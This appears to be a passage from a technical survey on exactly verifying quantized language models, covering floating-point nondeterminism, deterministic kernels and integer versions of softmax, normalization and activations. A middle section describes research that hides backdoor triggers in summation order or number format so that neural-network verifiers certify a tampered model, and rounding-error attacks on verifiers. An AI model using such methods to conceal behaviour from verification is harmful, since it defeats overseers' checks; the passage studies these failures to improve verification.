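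Rhyner and colleagues tested how often this holds while training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. They found that 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs. Their system computes the other outputs exactly by slower methods, such as integers that span several machine words. Training then gave bit-identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors. Each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary MXFP4 at the larger input sizes and up to 77.3% longer at the smaller ones. Group-wise sums can therefore be defined exactly and computed in hardware with a moderate slowdown. The same approach should extend to NVFP4, whose group scales are small integers times powers of two, but they did not build that version.

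Their check applies to the numbers in one run, but a verifier would need it to hold for every allowed input. Sometimes the format alone guarantees this. When all scales in a row are equal, each product is at most 12 × 12 = 144 units, so 4,096 products total at most 589,824. This leaves room below 2^24 for the scales to vary by a combined factor of 16. A verifier that can establish such a bound could replace the floating-point sum with an integer sum without loss. Activation scales are harder to handle because they depend on the largest value in each block of activations, which makes them unknowns in the formula. Multiplying by an unknown power of two is a shift by an unknown distance, which bit-vectors can express, but every possible distance adds a case.

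### Different precision in different parts

Developers rarely give every part of a model the same precision. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a block has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so compressing them saves most of the memory. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists what several large releases do:

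- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has its experts in MXFP4 and excludes attention, the router, the token embeddings and the output layer from quantization.
- Kimi K2 Thinking has 4-bit integer experts in groups of 32. The parts that gpt-oss excludes stay in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, along with a few others.
- DeepSeek's 4-bit release has experts in 4-bit floating point and most other parameters in 8-bit floating point.

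Using different bit-widths in different layers complicates verification only slightly, because the verifier's formula already has separate constraints for each neuron. Leaving parts of the model in floating point complicates it more. In gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, those parts include attention, so the formula would have to encode products of two unknowns together with floating-point rounding. It also needs constraints for each conversion between formats.

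The router selects the experts with the highest scores, so a difference in the last bit of one score can send a token through a different set of weights. The verifier also cannot leave out unselected experts, because the selection depends on the input. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts, and the formula must include all of them at every position in the text unless interval analysis excludes some.

Models with the same stored weights can also differ in the precision of their activations. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model with identical 4-bit weights but 4-, 8- or 16-bit activations. Their average scores on three benchmarks differed from the original model's by −0.74, −0.07 and +0.75 points, respectively. These differences may be mostly noise, but the three versions compute different functions. Kernels can also alter the scales. GPTQ normally computes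 with 16-bit scales, but the kernel Li and colleagues used for 8-bit activations stores them in 8 bits.

### Whether quantizing twice gives the same file

An exact proof covers only one quantized version of a model, so someone else who quantizes the same model with the same method can rely on the proof only if they get the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model files. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available. But none of the 198 fully recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to make the file, so by the study's standard, nobody could re-create any of them bit for bit from recorded information. This result mostly reflects poor record-keeping, since GGUF has no field for these settings.

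Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. The published information was enough to reproduce one file. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight on an x86 processor and five on an ARM processor. The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp, and their best attempt matched only 170 of its 339 tensors (arrays of weights).

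One missing setting is whether the compiler computes a·b + c as two operations, rounding after each, or fuses them and rounds once. The K-quant program searches for the scale that minimizes each group's error. When two scales are nearly tied, a difference in the last bit can change which one the program selects, and therefore the stored integers. Repeated runs of the program on the same machine always produced identical files, but with default settings, an Apple computer and an x86 computer produced different files for three of the four formats tested. Turning fusion off made the files match for all four formats, with a negligible loss in quality (a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744).

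The other setting is the mixed-precision recipe, which gives some tensors more bits than others. A label such as "Q4_K_M" does not determine which tensors get more. One publisher offered a 0.8-billion-parameter model in 23 formats. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the files from the labels alone, but they reproduced all of them with a list of each tensor's format.

Calibration statistics were harder to reproduce than the quantization. Liu and Tsai recomputed them for the same model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, yet quantizing with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of 335 tensors.

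The study did not test GPTQ or AWQ, which usually run on graphics processors. GPTQ may well be more sensitive, because each rounding decision changes the weights it rounds next. Li and colleagues found that rebuilding a model with a different random sample of calibration text shifted its divergence from the original by 0.5% to 1.6%.

The differences between machines affected only 0.22% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the median change was 0.014 standard deviations. But small changes can alter a model's output. Liu and Tsai deliberately edited the weights for a single token, moving none by more than 0.1 standard deviations, and changed the model's preferred next word on two of three prompts. For example, it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Accidental differences are much less likely to do this, but only a proof for the exact file can rule it out. One popular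 model can have dozens of such files. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running one new model at home, lists versions from 1 to 8 bits, with several sizes at most widths.

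## Floating-point execution and the lack of a single function

Two people with identical copies of a model file may run different functions. The file fixes the weights, but a floating-point result also depends on the order in which the machine adds the products. That order varies with the hardware and with how busy the server is.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Floating-point addition is not associative because the machine rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, which keeps 8 significant bits. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so a sum between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 therefore gives 1, while adding the two small numbers first and then adding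 1 gives about 1.0078.

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds to 1.

Integers don't have this problem. Counted in ten-thousandths, the sum is 16 + 27 + 10,000 = 10,043 in every order.

A language model adds thousands of products for each output of a layer, and the fastest order of addition depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With a small batch, many of the processor's cores would sit idle if each core computed whole sums, so the software often splits each sum into segments, gives them to different cores and then adds the partial results. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) explains that the number of segments depends on the shape of the matrices, and therefore on how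 many other requests are in the batch.

The result also depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) reports that the standard libraries select different kernels on different GPUs. Most matrix multiplication also runs on special circuits called tensor cores, whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document and has changed between generations.

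The number of GPUs that share a layer also affects how additions are grouped. In some layers, each GPU adds up its own part of every sum before the GPUs combine their results. One GPU might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while two might compute (a + b) + (c + d).

Little of this variation is random. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which traced most of it to changes in server load, which change the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results for identical inputs when the GPU model, the software, the quantization kernel and the number of GPUs per layer are fixed. One model file therefore defines a family of functions, one per configuration, and the user usually can't tell which one produced a given output.

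### How often the outputs differ

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and should therefore give the same text every time. They tested 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most. On the AIME'24 math competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the settings was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in half precision (FP16) and 0 in single precision (FP32). The length of its BF16 answers to the same question varied by about 9,200 tokens.

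The accuracy figure looks worse than it is because each of AIME'24's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On another benchmark with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 points in single precision, so higher precision made divergence rare but did not eliminate it.

Small rounding differences can have large effects because the top two tokens are sometimes nearly tied. In one example from the study, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the text continued with "have", which changed the context for every later token.

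Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching by running the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top-ranked next token differed at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing in any format.

Their results also show that a test can easily miss the problem. In BF16, about half of the positions had slightly different scores when the texts were 256 tokens long. With texts of 512 tokens, no scores differed at any batch size tested, apparently because the library happened to use the same order of addition.

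Fine-tuning models to widen the gap between the top two token scores cut the share of math answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as wide as before. A verifier could avoid the issue by proving that the top token always leads by more than rounding can shift the scores. This requires a proven limit on the shift, and an experiment gives only the largest shift observed.

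Changing the number format changes the output far more often than changing the batch. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with half precision on identical hardware, using six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, although repeated runs within each format were bit-identical. With TinyLlama, 59 of 100 math prompts diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16.

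Programs with different text can still behave the same way. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6% of the tasks. Results agreed less often on math problems, where one format led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one for 19% of the prompts. A property of the program's behavior may thus hold for every function in the family, but a verifier would have to prove it for each of them.

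### Sound in theory, unsound in deployment

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these rounding differences to defeat a verifier that treats the network's arithmetic as exact. They dimmed an image until it only just passed the verifier's robustness check. They then took the worst-case perturbation within the allowed radius and added random noise of about 0.0000002 per pixel until the running program misclassified the image. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of the same network. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least a few for each implementation.

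These images were at the very edge of robustness, so such a failure is unlikely to happen by accident. Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than needed does not solve the problem, because an attacker who also supplies the network can build in a multiplication by 10 million that turns a tiny rounding error into a large change in the scores.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Let r(x, E) be the set of possible outputs for input x in environment E, which includes the hardware, the number format and all orders of addition that may occur. The verifier must then prove that Q(z) holds for every x satisfying P and every z in r(x, E).

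Their hardest example is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24 in single precision. Adding from left to right gives 512. But 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so if 2^24 comes first and −2^24 last, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that works from left to right never rounds, so it returns exactly 512, which is correct for the real-valued neuron but wrong for a machine that adds in the second order.

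Szász and colleagues added neurons of this kind to a digit classifier as backdoor triggers. The classifier is 98.11% accurate normally and 0.11% accurate when the trigger fires. They ran the networks with order-based triggers in eight environments and tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on all the networks. A configuration counts as fooled if it declared even one image robust.

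| What fires the trigger | Environments where it fired | Verifier configurations fooled |
|---|---|---|
| A different number format | the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewer orders | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Very few orders | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

A change in batch size can be enough to trigger the hidden behavior. In PyTorch on a GPU, the first order-based network had an accuracy of 0.11% on single images and 98.11% in batches of ten. However, the network that defeated every verifier through the order of addition never showed the hidden behavior in any environment tested. The experiments prove that an attacker can hide behavior from a verifier, but they don't measure how often verifiers are wrong about networks that nobody has tampered with.

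Covering every possible summation order is hard because a verifier would need to find the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and they suspect the search is intractable in general. A more promising approach is to fix the order in deployment and have the verifier follow it, including the rounding. Works such as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) target floating-point execution.

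### Fixing the order

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes their adoption in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. These kernels are slow because they don't split the work in the way that keeps a processor busy. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang's normal mode and about 415 when one of the requests needed deterministic output. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for Llama-3 models.

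Gond and colleagues' system generates text with the fast kernels, then recomputes it in chunks of a fixed size and discards everything after the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The function to verify would then be the one the recomputation defines.

A fixed order for every batch size is not enough, because servers also vary how they split long prompts and whether they reuse stored results from earlier requests. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another serving program, by comparing the complete list of next-token scores. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category, and neither vLLM configuration matched on any of 90 comparisons between different ways of splitting a prompt.

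Their own system, Vosti, comes with a two-part proof. The first part shows that the scores depend only on the configuration and the tokens so far, not on scheduling or stored results. The second uses an SMT solver to show that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order however the server groups the work. Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's. The proof establishes that each configuration computes a single function, but it treats the kernels' arithmetic as a black box, so it implies nothing about what that function does with any prompt.

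Other work removes the dependence on hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) arranges each sum as a fixed binary tree that is the same on one GPU or eight. Cooper and colleagues avoid tensor cores and make the order of addition depend only on the shape of the matrices. Their matrix products were bit-identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs in all seven cases tested, but attention and normalization still run on ordinary kernels.

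A floating-point model can therefore have a single function, but that function is harder to verify than an integer one. A floating-point sum of 27,648 products rounds at nearly every step, and the formula has to include each rounding, whereas an integer sum rounds only once, at requantization. Giacobbe and colleagues also made their formulas solvable by rearranging the additions, but rearranging floating-point additions would generally change the function.

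### Integers, where the order does not matter

Computing only the sums in integers does not guarantee that different kernels will produce the same output. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 8-bit weights and activations on one GPU and changed only the kernel for the matrix products. Each kernel reproduced its own output exactly, but the two kernels' outputs differed for all 64 generated texts. The sums can't have caused these differences, because a 32-bit integer can hold any sum of up to 132,104 of these products exactly.

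The difference arises afterward, when the kernel multiplies the sum by two floating-point scales. Suppose the sum is 9, both scales are 0.16 and the machine keeps two significant digits. If the kernel multiplies the sum by one scale at a time, 9 × 0.16 rounds to 1.4, and 1.4 × 0.16 rounds to 0.22. If it multiplies the scales together first, 0.16 × 0.16 rounds to 0.026, and 9 × 0.026 rounds to 0.23.

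Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so with power-of-two scales both orders give the same result, except for extremely large or small values. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026), Chen requantized models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with such scales. The two kernels, which had produced different texts for every prompt, then produced identical texts for all eight prompts at each size. Perplexity changed by −0.28% to +0.48%. Everything outside these layers still ran in floating point on the same machine, so the result doesn't extend to other hardware.

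*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (Karim, 2026) presents tritify, a program that uses integers for every operation, including softmax and normalization. On a 512-token input, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave bit-identical scores on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor, with one thread or many. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, gave the same seven-token answer on three networked machines as on one, with identical intermediate results after all 46 layers. The GPU evidence is limited to a single matrix product, which matched the CPU result on an Apple chip.

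Tritify's integers are also wide. Its weights take about 19 bits each, so the converted Qwen2.5 file is larger than the 16-bit original, and a bit-vector solver would have to handle all those bits.

Karim points out that avoiding floating point does not by itself make a program reproducible. For example, tritify sets the scale of each array of activations from the array's largest value, and the array can include activations from other tokens and other requests. In an 8-bit version of this scheme, an activation of 0.26 in an array with a maximum of 12.7 would have a scale of 0.1 and become 3, representing 0.3. If another request raised the maximum to 25.4, the scale would be 0.2 and the same activation would become 1, representing 0.2. The result for one request therefore depends on the other requests in the array, even though every addition is exact.

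Karim measured this effect by processing a text all at once and then token by token. The scores differed, but the highest-scoring token stayed the same at every position tested. Fixing the scales in advance or computing them separately for each token removes the discrepancy. Karim credits detllm, the integer program for the smallest Qwen3 model, with producing scores that don't depend on how the text is processed. Fixed scales suit a verifier better because they add no unknowns to the formula.

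## Integer versions of softmax, normalization and GELU

Weighted sums are easy to compute with integers because a program can apply a shared scale after the addition. A transformer's other operations don't allow this. *ITA* (2023), which describes a chip for quantized transformers, makes this point about softmax. For example, the scores 0 and 1 give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, but doubling both scores changes the weights to 0.12 and 0.88.

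Most quantized models avoid the problem by computing these operations in floating point. Even recent training methods that multiply matrices in 4 or 8 bits keep the exponential in 16 or 32, according to Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*. An all-integer model needs an integer algorithm for each operation. Three sets of algorithms show the main options:

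- Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *I-BERT*, published one of the first complete sets, for a family of models that analyze text but don't generate it.
- Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *I-LLM*, developed a set for the Llama and OPT language models.
- Solberg defined a set for Qwen models in November 2026, as part of the Sable proof system.

The I-BERT models use LayerNorm for normalization and GELU as the activation function, while most current language models use RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

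### Softmax

Let M be the largest score in the row. Programs usually compute softmax as

p_i = exp(a_i − M) / Σ_j exp(a_j − M).

Subtracting M doesn't change the softmax over the real numbers. It keeps every exponential between 0 and 1, so an integer program only has to handle the gap M − a_i, which is never negative.

Solberg's function reads the exponential from a table scaled by 1,024. The entry for a gap g is 1,024·exp(−g), rounded to the nearest integer. With three scores whose gaps are 0, 1 and 2, the entries add up to 1,540:

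| Gap | Table entry | Entry divided by 1,540 | Real-valued softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 1 | 377 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 139 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A gap above about 7.63 gives exactly zero, because 1,024·exp(−g) is then less than one half. A real exponential never reaches zero.

The function doesn't actually compute the three weights. It multiplies the table entries by the values, adds up the products and divides once at the end. If the values are 100, −50 and 20, the sum is

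1,024·100 − 377·50 + 139·20 = 86,330,

and dividing by 1,540 gives 56.06, compared with 56.09 for the real-valued softmax. The division uses another table. The program shifts 1,540 left by five bits to get a 16-bit number, 49,280, and looks up 2^32/49,280, which rounds to 87,154. It shortens 86,330 to 674 by dropping seven bits, multiplies 674 by 87,154 and shifts the product right. The result is 7,171 in units of 1/128, or 56.02.

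Kim and colleagues avoided tables, which can be a burden on chips with little memory. They write the gap as z·ln 2 + r, where z is a whole number and r is less than ln 2. Then exp(−g) = 2^−z · exp(−r). The program handles 2^−z by shifting z bits to the right, and it replaces exp(−r) with a parabola:

exp(−r) ≈ 0.3585·(1.353 − r)² + 0.344.

Hu and colleagues use a straight line instead of a parabola, which leaves mostly shifts and additions. They also cut off the gaps at 15 so that 8 bits can cover the range. If a row spans that whole range, one integer step is 1/17. The same three gaps then produce very different integers in the three versions:

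| Version | Integers for gaps 0, 1, 2 | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg, table | 1024, 377, 139 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Kim and colleagues, steps of 0.01 | 27820, 10205, 3731 | 0.666, 0.244, 0.089 |
| Hu and colleagues, steps of 1/17 | 12, 4, 1 | 0.706, 0.235, 0.059 |

The errors in the last row come mostly from the coarse steps. With steps of about 0.01, the integers would be 69, 26 and 9, and the weights 0.663, 0.250 and 0.087. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) also found that precision matters. When integer polynomials replaced softmax, normalization and the activation function, Llama-3.1-8B failed completely until the inputs to softmax and normalization had 16 bits.

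Even two table-based versions can compute different functions, because designers treat large gaps differently. The softmax in *IntAttention* (2025) returns zero for gaps beyond a threshold, as Solberg's does. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, treats every gap above 8 as if it were 8, so those positions keep a small weight. Suppose one score exceeds 255 others by 20. Its weight is almost exactly 1 in real arithmetic and exactly 1 in Solberg's version, but only about 0.92 in NanoZK's. Such rows must be rare or harmless in ordinary text, because NanoZK's softmax changed GPT-2's perplexity by less than 0.01%.

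### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

*MIVE* (2026), a hardware design for these operations, gives both formulas. For a row of N numbers with mean μ and variance σ²,

LayerNorm(x)_i = γ_i·(x_i − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β_i

RMSNorm(x)_i = γ_i·x_i/√((1/N)·Σ_j x_j² + ε).

Training sets the constants γ_i and β_i, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm turns the row 30, −40, 120 into 0.40, −0.53 and 1.60 if every γ_i is 1 and ε is negligible.

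The square root is the difficult part, since the program must compute it for each row. Kim and colleagues use Newton's method on integers. To find the square root of n, the program starts from a power of two and repeatedly replaces its guess x with the average of x and n/x, rounded down, until the guess stops shrinking. For n = 200, it starts at 16, moves to 14 and stops. This is the correct root rounded down, because 14² = 196 and 15² = 225. For any 32-bit number, the method converges within four steps, each of which includes a division.

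Hu and colleagues avoid those divisions by finding the root one bit at a time, starting with the highest. Their published pseudocode probably differs slightly from the program they ran. It squares the sum of the row instead of summing the squares, as RMSNorm requires, so the row 3, −3 would have size 0. It also starts the root at 1 instead of 0, and so returns 4 for an input of 15. These are presumably misprints, but they show why a bit-precise formula should be based on the code that runs.

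Solberg's function uses a table for the reciprocal of the square root. For the row 30, −40, 120, it works as follows:

- Add up the squares, plus 1 to rule out zero: 900 + 1,600 + 14,400 + 1 = 16,901.
- Look up 127·2^15/√16,901, which rounds to 32,011.
- Multiply each number by 32,011 and divide by 2^15, rounding to the nearest integer. This gives 29, −39 and 117.

The new row points in nearly the same direction as the old one and has a length of about 127. The next weight matrix includes the constants γ_i. The table covers only numbers from 2^14 up to 2^16, so the program first shifts other sums by an even number of bits to bring them into that range. The next layer's requantization corrects for the shift.

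*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* describes using tables for the exponential and GELU but an integer algorithm for the inverse square root. It also treats ε as part of the model's definition. If a model file doesn't specify ε, the program either uses the architecture's published default or does not run the model.

### GELU and SwiGLU

GELU is a smooth function that is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones:

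GELU(x) = (x/2)·(1 + erf(x/√2)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Kim and colleagues approximate erf with a parabola that levels off at 1:

erf(u) ≈ 1 − 0.2888·(min(u, 1.769) − 1.769)² for u ≥ 0.

For negative u, the approximation uses the same curve with the sign reversed. At x = 1, it gives a GELU value of 0.837, compared with the true value of 0.841. Its largest error for x between −4 and 4 is 0.018.

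SwiGLU computes two weighted sums for each feed-forward unit, a gate g and a second sum u, and outputs

SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + exp(−g)).

Solberg's function looks up SiLU(g) in a table with 32,769 entries and multiplies the result by u. If g falls outside the table's range, the function has no defined output, which is one reason it is partial.

Hu and colleagues compute SiLU from their integer exponential. To keep the exponents manageable, they subtract the largest gate value M in the row and use

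1/(1 + exp(−g)) = exp(g − M)/(exp(g − M) + exp(−M)).

M cancels out over the real numbers, but integer arithmetic rounds the exponentials, so changing M can change the result. The output of one unit can therefore depend on the gate values of all the others, and a verifier can't treat SiLU as a function of a single number, which it can do with Solberg's table.

### Accuracy and exactness are separate questions

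Kim and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.0019 for softmax, but this is the largest gap between their approximation of the exponential and the exponential itself. Such errors measure how closely an integer version follows the original function, which does not affect whether a formula can describe the integer version exactly. Another integer approximation of GELU that they tested had a maximum error of 0.068, nearly four times that of their own GELU approximation, and a verifier could encode it just as exactly.

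Every step above can be encoded because it maps a fixed number of input bits to a fixed number of output bits by a definite rule. Marchisio, Dura and colleagues (2023), in *SwiftTron*, designed a chip that computes I-BERT's operations, and a chip design is a network of logic gates like those bit-blasting produces. Solberg wrote the whole Qwen function as equations and table look-ups and proved that each operation's constraints allow exactly one output.

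The rule must be deterministic. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a training method that computes softmax with an integer table and an integer reciprocal, but then rounds the weights up or down at random. A verifier could encode this rounding only by treating the random bits as additional inputs.

Even an exact encoding of the integer version proves nothing about the original floating-point model. As Solberg notes, the statement that Sable proves doesn't involve the 16-bit original. Even if the two functions agree closely on ordinary text, they can differ greatly on unusual inputs. Suppose one score is 7.7 higher than each of 10,000 others, and its value is 100 while every other value is −100. In real arithmetic, each of the others has a tiny weight, but together they have 82% of the total, so the output is about −64. In Solberg's version, the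 table entries for all 10,000 are zero, so the output is about 100.

This row is contrived and may never occur in a real model. But to carry a proof over to the original, a verifier would have to rule out every such case or at least bound its effect on the final answer.

### What each step adds to the formula

A verifier can write most of these steps with the methods it uses for classifiers, but many of the constants become unknowns.

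The maximum M of a row of n scores must satisfy M ≥ a_i for every score a_i and M = a_i for at least one. These constraints require n comparisons and a choice among n cases.

**Table look-up.** *QNNVerifier* (2021) notes that ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the only common activation function with an efficient SMT encoding, a single if-then-else. Replacing the others with look-up tables makes verification much faster, and Sena and colleagues calculate how many entries a table needs to approximate a smooth function to a given accuracy. In Solberg's function, the tables are part of the definition, so they add no error.

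Table look-ups are difficult for the solver because it must account for every entry the program might read. The exponential table has up to 1,025 different outputs, from 0 to 1,024. Encoding each look-up in the style of QVIP, the integer-programming tool, would therefore take up to 1,025 variables, and each attention head needs one look-up for every pair of positions it compares.

Interval analysis can reduce this number. If it shows that a gap lies between 0.9 and 1.1, only 76 outputs remain. The output is exactly 0 when the gap is above 7.63. This makes the integer softmax less faithful to the original, but it lets the verifier delete a position from the weighted sum if interval analysis shows that its gap is always above that threshold.

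**Division.** For the example neuron, y = floor(s/4) became 4y ≤ s ≤ 4y + 3. To divide by an unknown positive sum D, the verifier can write

D·y ≤ s ≤ D·y + D − 1.

This is just as exact, but D·y is a product of two unknowns. The formula must also give the product enough bits, or the product could overflow and a wrong y could satisfy the inequalities.

**Square root.** The verifier doesn't need to encode the steps of Newton's method. The integer r is the square root of n, rounded down, exactly when r is not negative and

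r² ≤ n ≤ r² + 2r.

This shortcut is valid only if the program really does return the rounded-down root for every input, which the misprinted pseudocode would not.

**Sum of squares.** Qwen2.5-32B normalizes rows of 5,120 numbers, so each normalization squares 5,120 unknowns. It then multiplies each of those unknowns by another unknown, the factor from the table.

The table below lists the number of these steps for the main operations. The softmax row covers one attention head with 128 value channels, at a position that attends to n positions. It excludes the products needed to compute the scores.

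| Operation | Choices and look-ups | Products of two unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax and weighted values | maximum of n scores, n exponentials, 1 reciprocal | 128 for each of the n positions, plus 128 for the division |
| RMSNorm, 5,120 numbers | up to 14 possible shifts, 1 reciprocal square root | 5,120 squares and 5,120 other products |
| SwiGLU, one unit | 1 SiLU look-up | 1 |
| GELU with a table, one unit | 1 GELU look-up | none |

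The move from GELU to SwiGLU made verification harder. A feed-forward layer with GELU multiplies unknowns only by constant weights, but one with SwiGLU also multiplies two unknowns together in every unit. Solberg's function also sets an 8-bit scale for many rows from each row's largest entry, and each scale adds another maximum and another shift by an unknown distance.

### Why unknown products are hard

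In a classifier, multiplication by a known weight reduces to a few shifts and additions, and *Neural Model Checking* (2024) rewrites all such multiplications this way. When both factors are unknown, the solver can't tell which shifted copies to add. *PolySAT* (2024) gives the general form,

p·q = Σ_i 2^i·p[i]·q,

where p[i] is bit i of p. Each bit decides whether one copy of q counts.

The resulting circuits are not especially large, but even a small formula can be very hard to solve. Diagrams in Preiner's *Challenges in Bit-Vector Reasoning* (2024) show about 200 logic gates for an 8-bit multiplier and about 900 for a 16-bit one. Preiner used a solver to prove a·b = b·a from the circuits alone. The proof took 0.6 seconds at 8 bits, 18 seconds at 10 bits and 2,188 seconds at 13 bits, although the 13-bit formula has only 1,152 variables.

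In practice, solvers have a built-in rule for a·b = b·a, so they don't need to search. Preiner's second example is an equation that mixes multiplication with bitwise operations, for which the solvers had no suitable rule. Five solvers failed to prove it for 16-bit numbers within an hour, while a simple program checked all 4.3 billion pairs in about 13 seconds. A transformer has far too many possible inputs to check them all.

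Solvers can solve some problems that involve multiplication. In a 2024 competition, they solved 98.7% of 10,703 bit-vector problems, 84% of which included arithmetic. Of the 143 unsolved problems, 140 included arithmetic.

Solvers can reduce this work by leaving multiplications out of the formula at first. *An Incremental Abstraction Scheme for Solving Hard SMT-Instances over Bit-Vectors* (2020) replaces multiplication, division and remainder with looser constraints and tightens them only as needed. In *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*, Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar (2024) treat each product as a free number. When the solver's candidate solution gives a product an impossible value, they add a fact about multiplication, such as that a product is odd only if both factors are odd. If no remaining fact rules out the value, the solver uses the full multiplication circuit.

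Their method improved performance on many different problems, but in practice they apply it only to numbers of at least 32 bits. Most of the factors in Solberg's function have between 8 and 24 bits. The main difficulty for a transformer is probably the number of products and how they feed into one another, so techniques for very wide numbers may not help much.

A different softmax could simplify the look-ups. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters whose exponential had only five possible values, plus zero for large gaps, so each look-up would have six possible outcomes instead of 1,025. After 2.5 billion tokens of training, its perplexity was about 2% higher than that of the same model with ordinary softmax. An all-integer version would still need an exact rule for the division, which they computed in floating point, and the products of unknowns would remain.

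## Activation outliers and the accuracy of all-integer models

A model built entirely from integer operations can still be inaccurate, because the activations passed between those operations must also fit into few bits. A large language model produces some activations that are far larger than the rest, and these activation outliers force a coarse scale on every other number in their row.

### What an outlier does to its row

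Solberg's function stores most rows of activations as integers from −127 to 127 with one power-of-two scale, the smallest at which the whole row fits. The row (3, 5, 100) fits unchanged. The row (3, 5, 1200) must be divided by 16 to fit, which gives about 0.19, 0.31 and 75, so the function stores (0, 0, 75). The outlier can be recovered exactly, since 16 × 75 = 1,200, but the 3 and the 5 are lost. A row of Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 entries, so one outlier can turn thousands of small values into zeros. These losses can add up because the next layer computes weighted sums over the whole row.

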